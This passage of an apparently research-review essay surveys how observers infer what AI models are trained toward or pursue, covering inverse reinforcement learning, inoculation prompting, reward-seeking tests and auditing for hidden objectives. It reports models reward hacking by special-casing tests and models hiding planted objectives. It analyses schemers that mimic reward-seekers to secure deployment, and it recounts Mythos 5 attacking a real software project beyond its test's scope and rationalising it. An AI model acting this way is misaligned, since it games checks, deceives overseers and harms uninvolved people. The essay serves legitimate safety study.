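Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, is common, but it does not settle whether models want reward. A model that writes special-case code to pass an incorrect test may want reward, or it may just have a habit of making tests pass. Mallen also mentions that a well-meaning model might conclude from its rewards that the developers want special cases. Telling this model that they don't would change its behaviour, while a reward-seeker's response would depend on whether it thought the grader had changed.

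Apollo Research's experiment uses this kind of difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The researchers changed those beliefs by fine-tuning models on invented papers, news articles and textbooks, because a capable model may recognise a false preference stated in the prompt as a test and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. One copy of a model was trained on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. Another copy was trained on the reverse. If the first copy then used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. Including an authority who disagrees with the grader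 matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that the user shared it.

They applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to any authority described in the documents. In evaluations about falsified logs and broken promises, beliefs about the grader had little effect on an early version's honesty but a large effect on a late version's.

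This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to what it thinks graders want, at least without safety training. It does not show that the model ultimately wants reward. A high score could come from a reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval for its own sake, or from a schemer, which uses that approval to protect some other goal, because the definition deliberately covers both.

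### Asking for the behaviour that training should not teach

A trainer who can't fix the reward may still be able to change what the model learns from it. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds to each training prompt an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by fine-tuning models on example responses in four settings.

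| Model | What the examples contained | What the added instruction said |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Code that works only for the visible test | Write code that passes only this test |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews, with high ratings whenever they mention ambiance | Reviews that mention ambiance have higher ratings |
| Gemma 2B | Praise for users whose mathematical answers were always right | The user's answer is correct |
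| Qwen-2-7B | Persuasive but abusive replies to online posts | Write a mean reply |

The settings in the middle rows resemble the corridors. Because every user in Gemma's training data was right, "agree with the user" and "agree if the answer is correct" fit the examples equally well. Without inoculation, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The inoculation instruction made this less common, usually with a small loss of mathematical accuracy.

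In each setting, the better instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour and largely preserved what the model was supposed to learn. Even when all the coding examples were hacks, models trained with two of the four instructions wrote correct solutions more often than the original model. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse, so a difference between training and test prompts does not by itself explain the result. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced Gemma's false agreement, while the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" reduced it much less.

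Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a simple formula. Let b be how often the original model shows the behaviour under an ordinary prompt, bₛ how often it does so with the added instruction, and T how often the training examples show it. If training fits the examples perfectly and a share k of the change carries over to ordinary prompts, the final rate under an ordinary prompt is

b + k(T − bₛ).

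Suppose a model hacks 5% of the time normally and 80% of the time when instructed to, all the examples are hacks, and k = 1. Training with the instruction raises the normal rate to 5 + (100 − 80) = 25%, while training without it raises the rate to 5 + (100 − 5) = 100%. As in Brown and Young's model of the maze agents, the model learns only from the gap between what it already does and what the examples show.

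The formula predicts that instructions which bring out more of the behaviour before training will give better protection. This was broadly true in tests of all four kinds of behaviour, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. However, the prediction failed for Qwen-2-7B on the coding task, where none of the instructions made the original model hack, yet they still helped. When bₛ = 0, the formula allows this only if training under one prompt carries over poorly to another, and the results with unrelated instructions suggest that poor carry-over does not fully explain the benefit.

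Inoculation also seems to leave the behaviour in place but tie it to the instruction. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, studied a version that mixes in harmless examples. When someone typed the training instruction into the finished models, 12% to 32% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the informative comparisons. For a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, replacing the instruction with a specially trained token that users can't type reduced the rate from 32% to 0.1%. Asking whether such a model "has" the bad motive therefore makes little sense without specifying the prompt.

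### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

Reward hacking can come from bad examples as well as bad rewards. Lu Wang and co-authors (2026) showed that a small fraction of hacking examples in the fine-tuning data is enough to teach a model to hack. They used Countdown-Code, an environment where the model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the test. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes a case where filtering every hack out of the training data did not prevent hacking.

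The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and it did so in 28% of its solutions. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked these with a language model and by hand, which left 146. Then they trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, including the reasoning that preceded the code, but without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than before. Training on the same solutions with the original prompt made it hack less.

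The difference probably comes from the reasoning. Half of the honest solutions mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The instructions in the original prompt explained these thoughts. Trained without that prompt, the model learned to have them without being instructed to, and sometimes acted on them. This is the reverse of inoculation, because the training prompt encourages the behaviour less than the prompt that produced the examples.

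The effect depended on how much the model already hacked. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, leaving out the original prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The transfer to other models suggests that the cause was not just a hidden statistical trace of GPT-4o-mini.

Supporters of Turner's view saw the result as a success, since what the model learned depended on why it had given an answer as well as on the answer. A commenter replied that this conflates two claims. The experiment supports the first, that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. The second is that training strengthens whichever hidden computation produced an answer. But the gradient favours any easy way of producing the same words, which could be a different computation from the original one. Training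 on the code without the reasoning would help to separate the claims, but the researchers had not done this.

### How far a learned hack spreads

A model that learns to reward hack may do so only under the prompt used in training or under almost any prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that this depends on how close the training prompt brings the model to its "default persona", the way it behaves without special instructions. They fine-tuned two models on four behaviours, including reward hacking, under 15 system prompts, producing 120 trained models. Before fine-tuning, they measured closeness by comparing each model's average internal activations under each prompt with those under the default prompt. The further a training prompt was from the default, the more the learned behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of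 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

They also changed this distance deliberately. Under one prompt, "Playful Mentor", hacking was initially 18.5 percentage points more common than under other prompts. The difference disappeared when they first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under this prompt as it would by default. In the other direction, they taught Qwen3-4B to hack under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and it hacked in about 69% of tasks under both this prompt and others. When they mixed the same hacking examples with the original model's own responses to the default prompt, it hacked in 85% of tasks under the training prompt but only 9% under others.

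For reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems. The flawed grader gave full reward to any solution that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The table shows how often the finished models exploited this flaw with an incorrect solution, and how often they solved the problems.

| Training method | Hacking, ordinary programming prompt | Hacking, prompt that forbids it | Accuracy, ordinary prompt |
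|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty on change under the training prompt | 0% | 0% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty on change under the default prompt | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% |

With ordinary GRPO, the model learned a hack that an explicit prohibition did not stop. Inoculation helped much less than it had with example responses, and its effect varied widely between runs. This calls for caution, because Africa and Holmes report that inoculation was used in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Penalising changes to the model's default behaviour almost eliminated hacking while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

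The models in this last result may have received different rewards, even though they faced the same grader. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the hack, so reinforcement learning had fewer successes to strengthen. The experiments with fixed examples are therefore better evidence that context shapes generalization. None of them shows that a persona contains a lasting motive, because they measure how often a behaviour occurs under various prompts, and a habit of special-casing tests could produce the same results.

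### What an observer would infer

During training, a schemer can behave exactly like a reward-seeker, so an observer using inverse reinforcement learning can't always tell which motive is behind the behaviour. Let G be a policy's expected return. Suppose a schemer believes its chance of deployment is p + cG, for some positive c, and values deployment at W > 0. If it cares about nothing else in training, its expected utility is W(p + cG). This is a positive multiple of G plus a constant, so the schemer ranks all policies just as a reward-seeker does. An observer would infer the training reward in both cases, up to the usual ambiguities. If the agents were softmax-rational, a larger W would look like a higher β, meaning fewer mistakes.

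A reward-seeker and a schemer could behave differently even in training if the chance of deployment doesn't simply rise with average return. Suppose developers deploy any agent that scores above 0.5. A safe action always scores 0.8, while a gamble scores 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The reward-seeker gambles because the gamble's average score is 0.9, but the schemer takes the safe action because it guarantees deployment. An observer could notice this difference, but so could the trainer, and training would push the schemer towards the gamble anyway.

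The trainer also knows what the grader rewards. An observer who sees a model special-case a test can't tell whether this earned reward or was an ordinary mistake, and so wouldn't know when the grader's rewards conflict with the intended task. Apollo Research could create such a conflict because it chose what its models would believe about the grader. An observer can look for conflicts in deployment, where the trainer has no rewards to consult. Investigators may also be able to replay an incident with altered facts or search a model's weights for signs of its motive. But however long someone watches, if they see only behaviour in situations where all the motives lead to the same action, they learn nothing about which motive the agent has.

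## Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose the agent's environment can set up situations in which two objectives lead to different actions, rather than wait for them to occur. Psychologists do this when they build mazes for mice. Amin and Singh work out how much an observer can learn about an optimal agent by building a series of environments, each chosen based on what the agent has done so far.

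### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. No experiment can separate such functions. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as merely representational, like the choice between dollars and cents. They call all other ambiguity "experimental", meaning that the environments tried so far don't separate two reward functions but some other environment would.

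In their set-up, rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, and tasks never end. Two reward functions are then equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. (In the corridor, adding a constant does matter, because reaching the coin ends the episode.) The observer can therefore rescale any reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, unless the reward is the same everywhere. Such a reward fits any behaviour, so no series of experiments can exclude it.

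This list of equivalences omits potential shaping because the shaping term depends on two states, while Amin and Singh's rewards depend on one. If rewards may depend on both the old state and the new one, rewards that differ only by shaping are also equivalent, and only a change in the discount factor could distinguish them.

Suppose first that the observer can choose any transition probabilities. Amin and Singh's method begins by finding the best and worst states. The observer divides the states into pairs and gives the agent the "stay" and "switch" buttons from the earlier example, which let it remain in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. If an optimal agent leaves A for B, then B is worth at least as much as A. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state.

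The observer then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α per step. Take a state worth 0.7:

- With α = 0.5, the agent stays, so the state is worth at least 0.5.
- With α = 0.25, it gambles, so the state is worth at most 0.75.
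- With α = 0.375, it stays, so the value is between 0.625 and 0.75.

Each experiment halves the remaining range for every state at once, so the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, the observer needs about 27 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

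Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also study an observer who has to pick from a fixed set of environments. Suppose an agent in a maze walks to x along a route that passes through y. It may value only x, or also value y a little. If the observer adds walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is only 4 steps away, and the agent now settles at y, then y must have some value. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of what x is worth.

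Their greedy rule picks, for each experiment, the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions, even if the agent's response is the least informative one possible. The rule needs at most about 7n experiments to guarantee nearly as much elimination as the best strategy could with n, with a shortfall of no more than a thousandth of the total volume.

They tested this on simulated 10 × 10 mazes, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer saw the agent's whole policy in each maze. With the best single maze they tried, the estimated reward for at least one cell was wrong by more than 5. After 25 greedily chosen mazes, the largest error averaged 0.27. The better of two methods for choosing mazes at random only reduced it to 0.97, which the greedy rule had matched after 16 mazes. The random methods also seemed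 to stop improving, perhaps because the observer could learn nothing more from typical random mazes.

### Two discount factors or two sets of dynamics

An agent that maximises its return plus an entropy bonus reveals more in each environment than an optimal agent does, so the observer needs fewer environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two are typically enough. They start from their formula for the rewards that fit a policy,

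f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s),

in which v could be any function of the state. Suppose two agents share the reward function f but have different discount factors or dynamics. Each agent's policy gives an expression for f. Setting the two expressions equal, with a tilde marking everything that belongs to the other agent, gives

λ log(π(a|s)/π̃(a|s)) = γE[v(s′)] − v(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)] + ṽ(s).

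The observer knows the left side from behaviour. There are |S||A| of these equations, one for each state and action, and only 2|S| unknowns, the values v(s) and ṽ(s). Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equations with 0 on the left side hold only when v or ṽ is constant. They prove (Theorem 2) that behaviour in such a pair determines the reward up to an added constant, provided some reward function fits both agents. Because λ is known, the observer also learns the scale of the rewards, which Amin and Singh's observer can't.

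In the two-button example with γ = 0.5, an agent that likes particular buttons and an agent that likes state B both press "switch" in A 80% of the time. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards count. The agent that likes particular buttons still switches 80% of the time, but the agent that likes B switches only about 60% of the time, because its immediate rewards for the two buttons in A differ by 0.386.

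An observer who sees the 60% can calculate everything else except a constant. The log odds of switching are 1.386 with γ = 0.5 and 0.386 with γ = 0, so looking ahead accounts for a difference of 1. That difference equals 0.5 × (v(B) − v(A)), so B must be worth 2 more than A. The observer could also get this result without making the agent less patient, by ending the episode after every press, as long as the agent knows the episode will end.

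In practice the observer has to estimate the percentages from a limited number of presses. About 50 presses in A are enough to tell 80% from 60% with a 5% chance of error. If the new discount factor were 0.45 instead of 0, the agent that likes B would switch 78% of the time, and the observer would need about 6,500 presses to tell that from 80%. Cao and colleagues say more generally that the equations should be well conditioned, so that small errors in the measured policies don't produce large errors in the inferred values.

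It is hard to tell from the definition whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a rank test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack these pairs for all the actions into one matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where rank is the number of independent columns. With three agents, the corresponding matrix needs rank 3|S| − 1.

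If only the discount factor differs, the actions must lead to sufficiently different places. The "stay" and "switch" buttons meet this condition, but two buttons with the same effect would not, however much the discount factor changed. In a grid of 100 cells, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward function up to a constant from two agents that differed only in how often their moves went wrong, and also from two that differed only in their discount factor.

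An observer can't identify some rewards, however many agents it watches. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't affect. An agent that gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day then behaves exactly like one that doesn't. Changing how often it rains wouldn't reveal the difference. The observer would have to give the agent some influence over the weather, or at least over whether the agent experiences it.

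This ambiguity may not matter for predicting what the agent will do. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which every reward function that fits the observed agents also leads to optimal behaviour in a given new environment. They tested it on a windy grid, where the wind pushes the agent but the agent can't affect the wind. Once they had observed agents in four wind conditions, observing more agents added no information about the reward. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it was good enough to train an optimal agent for a wind pattern that none of the four had faced.

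Assumptions about the reward can also replace observations. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the matrix for two agents had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales, made it possible to recover the reward exactly. All of these results rely on a correct behavioural model, since no number of environments would distinguish between Armstrong and Mindermann's mirrored agents.

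### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A trainer usually samples training levels from a fixed distribution, and levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy may be rare in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return under the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. In their setting, a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing. All returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

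Their Theorem 1 states that if α is no larger than ε, at least one policy that meets this standard in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC on average there. Suppose that in 1% of the corridor levels, the agent starts in cell 2 and the coin is in cell 0. An agent that heads for the end loses 0.9 in each of these levels, which is 0.009 averaged over all levels. A trainer who tolerates an average loss of 0.01 would accept this agent.

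The alternative is to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return in a level. An adversary chooses levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and the agent trains on those levels. If the agent headed for the end, the adversary would choose only levels with the coin in cell 0. The average loss would be 0.9 instead of 0.009, and training would strongly favour turning round.

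Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the best possible result on this objective also has a return within ε of the optimum in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy within ε of the best result therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in every mixture of levels. If the adversary looked for low returns instead of high regret, it could choose levels where even the best policy earns little, such as a corridor with the coin walled off, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

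Theorem 1 shows only that ordinary training may accept the wrong policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments in three kinds of maze. Two resemble Langosco and colleagues' mazes, one with cheese that is usually in a corner and one with keys and chests. In the third, the cheese is usually on a dish. When levels were sampled randomly, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the maze with the dish. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels was enough to make a large difference.

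The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it was given the exact best possible return for every level, which a trainer would rarely have.

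Without that knowledge, the methods used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level to estimate the best possible return. This worked badly in the maze with keys and chests, where the version with edits did worse than random sampling. Distinguishing levels in that maze have few chests, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by luck, and the adversary underestimates how much better the agent could do.

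The adversary also has to find a distinguishing level before it can choose one. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the methods failed when such levels were too rare or missing. When edits could create them, the method could prevent the problem even if the original distribution contained none.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels the adversary finds. Friedl and colleagues' code checker violates this assumption. An agent that predicts the engineer's verdict has zero regret even in levels where the engineer is wrong, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

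### Replaying an incident with different facts

Observers can also investigate a past action by replaying the events that led to it with some facts changed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after a cybersecurity test in July 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that language models took unsanctioned actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project, though no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

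Mythos 5 had described the project's maintainer as a simulated character. It might have wrongly believed this, in which case evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it, or it might have continued regardless. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested these possibilities by changing what the model knew. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the model was using the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator generating the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

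After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results rule out that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about the maintainer. The prohibition had a large effect, so the model was not simply ignoring the summary either. It is less clear what the model believed while attacking, because it often still argued that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer could just as well have written that file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the same conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of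 motivated reasoning, probably to complete the task, but they had only indirect evidence about its cause.

Eight models also went through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Removing those obstacles from the scenarios might therefore show a difference between these two models, which had the same record in this test.

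Opus 5.5 also considered the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, so its better record may partly reflect an ability to recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of the replays because it was so aware of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously when a model says that its surroundings are simulated, as Mythos 5 had said of a real person.

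Choosing environments therefore helps observers and trainers only if someone, or some automatic search, can find a situation that separates the objectives, build it, and get the agent to treat it as real. Making a situation both safe and convincing can be hard. AISI's original test gave the models access to the real internet, which made it realistic but let them act against outsiders. The replays used a simulator to prevent this, which gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw.

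## Observers who see more than finished behaviour

An observer who can't build a safe and convincing test may have other evidence. Developers, and sometimes outside auditors, can see how an agent changed during training, the probability of each of its outputs, its training data, or its weights. Some of this evidence is about the training reward, and some is about the learned objective.

| What the observer also sees | What this can reveal | Main gap |
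|---|---|---|
| Successive policies during learning | The training reward | Reward functions that produce the same updates |
| Output probabilities before and after training | The training reward, up to a constant for each prompt | Training may stop short of the optimum |
| Training data | The training reward, with clues to the learned objective | Objectives that fit the same data |
| Weights | The learned objective | Which inputs to try, and what the internal activity means |

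### Watching an agent learn

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) presents a method that infers the reward from how a learner's policy changes. Its motivating example is a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert avoids and so reveals more than the expert does about which situations are bad.

They assume that the learner follows the policy gradient and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let c be the list of weights. The expected return is then a sum, with the same weights, of how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect. Its gradient is Mc, where each column of the matrix M gives the effect of the policy's parameters on one feature. An update with learning rate α therefore changes the parameters by

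Δ = αMc.

An observer who knows Δ, α and M can solve for c, using least squares if there are several updates. The solution is unique if no feature's column is a linear combination of the others when all the updates are stacked.

Suppose an agent chooses between three buttons, which give a red token, a blue token and nothing, respectively. The agent starts with equal probabilities and α is 0.6. If red tokens are worth 1 and blue tokens 0.5, the first update changes the buttons' parameters by 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The difference between the red and empty buttons' parameters therefore grows by 0.2. This must equal 0.6 × ⅓ × c_red, so c_red is 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for blue. The finished agent would press the red button every time, which shows only that red is worth more than blue or nothing.

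This method can't separate features that always occur together. In the training corridors, "enters the coin's cell" and "enters the last cell" have identical columns in M, so the observer can recover only the sum of their weights from the updates. If the features instead gave every state and action its own reward, the observer could not rule out potential shaping, because shaping leaves the exact updates unchanged. Watching such an agent learn therefore leaves the same ambiguities as seeing the finished policy of a softmax-rational agent.

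In practice the observer has to estimate M from trajectories. Ramponi and colleagues show that part of the resulting error shrinks only with more trajectories from each policy, not with more updates, though this part made little difference in their experiments. If the observer doesn't know the policy's parameters or the learning rates, their algorithm fits a policy to each batch of trajectories, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and estimating the reward weights. It can't recover the scale of the reward, because doubling all the weights and halving all the learning rates gives the same updates.

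*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. The observer sees every state and action but not the policy's parameters. The method pools consecutive episodes and fits one policy to each pool, which reduces sampling error but mixes slightly different policies. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the bound on the squared error from fitting a single episode is 0.2. If consecutive policies differ by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance, pooling ten episodes reduces the bound to about 0.07. If they may differ by as much as 0.01, pooling does not reduce the bound below 0.2, however many episodes are pooled.

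The method therefore assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small learning rate that the observer knows. It also compares changes in the fitted policy's parameters with those given by the update formula, although two neural networks can behave identically with different parameters. Sivakumar and colleagues tested the method on simple motion-planning problems, so it is unclear how well it would work for a large network.

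Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would recover only what drove training, which may differ from what the agent will pursue. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, kept preferences from earlier goals. Someone who watched only the second stage of an agent's training could correctly infer a reward for red crosses and still mispredict many of its choices.

### Inferring the reward behind a language model's training

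With language models, researchers have mostly compared outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward. Their reconstruction scores a text by a weighted sum of the original model's internal features, with weights chosen so that non-toxic text scores higher than toxic text by a margin.

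The inferred reward for the smaller model correctly classified 84% of 500 held-out comments, half of them toxic, and the one for the larger model correctly classified 88.5%. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier used in training. That accuracy is useful for detecting toxicity, but a faithful copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes as the classifier.

They also used the inferred rewards to retrain the models from the same starting point. The smaller model's rate of toxic continuations fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The original reward had barely changed the larger model, so matching its effect is a weak test of the inferred rewards.

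Many different rewards fit about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues show eight versions, out of 60 saved during fitting, that were similarly accurate but gave very different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength, because a practitioner can pick the version that suits a task or combine several. This makes sense for training another model, but the practitioner's choice is not evidence of how the first model was trained.

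In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead keep a probability distribution over the weights. They treat each output of the trained model as preferred to the original model's output for the same prompt, and apply the formula for a noisy judge. They tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The inferred reward scored the trained model's output higher in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. In a second task, about helpfulness, it ranked about 73% of pairs correctly for both models.

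To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues divide the data into five rounds and start each round from the previous round's distribution. Accuracy was about the same as with a single round (75% against 76%), but the distribution was far narrower. A logarithmic measure of its volume fell from −196 to −897, which they interpret as less ambiguity about the reward.

This interpretation may be wrong. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the same data into rounds doesn't change the result, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from the approximation. That approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity an auditor cares about. Suppose the coin and the end of the corridor always appear together, their weights each have a prior variance of 1, and the auditor measures the sum of the weights 99 times with a noise variance of 1. The measurements provide no information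 about the difference between the weights, so its variance should stay at 2. The independent approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and the difference a variance of 0.02, which makes the ambiguity look resolved when it isn't.

The practical results are more encouraging. Training on the first round's reward produced broken fragments that avoided toxic words, while rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward. The uncertainty estimates also helped detect outputs from prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.86 to 0.88, against less than 0.6 for an ordinary toxicity score.

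*Learning from Failures* concentrates on the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, and requires a wider margin between the two scores in each pair. It proves that this leaves fewer candidate rewards. But any additional requirement can do that, and because the auditor chooses the margin rather than observing it, it could exclude the true reward. The tests used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs for each. A 360-million-parameter model retrained on the inferred reward produced about 6% toxic outputs, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

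The two variants that found failures without knowing the true labels had the best F1 scores, a common measure of classification accuracy, but the rewards they reconstructed were furthest from the true reward. Their distances were 0.82 and 0.85 after adjusting for level and scale, compared with about 0.7 for standard methods. *Learning from Failures* states in its text that one such variant had the smallest distance, but this contradicts its reported numbers. The closest variant, at 0.63, used the true labels to find its failures.

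All three methods estimate the training reward. Their retraining tests show that an inferred reward can produce similar behaviour on similar prompts, but many other rewards would too. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what the trained model would pursue in a new kind of situation.

An auditor with exact output probabilities could calculate the training reward more directly. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the output probabilities have changed. (This β sets the strength of the penalty, and is not the β of a softmax-rational agent.) At the optimum, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), so

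R = β log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt.

If β is 0.1 and training raises one answer's probability from 1% to 4% while lowering another's from 2% to 1%, the first answer earned about 0.21 more reward than the second. Real training may stop before the optimum, which would make the estimate wrong. For prompts that training didn't cover, the formula only redescribes how the model's behaviour changed. If an agent had learned to head for the end of the corridor, an observer who applied the formula to a level with the coin elsewhere would conclude that the trainer had rewarded reaching the end.

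### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find an objective that a model was hiding. They taught a language model about supposed errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal this goal. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so a list of rewarded behaviours would not have fully described its objective.

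Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters, but with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game many times. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Single agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, and combining many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often,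 then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

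| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A copy of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Answers that continue from openings written by a helper model | 51.6% |
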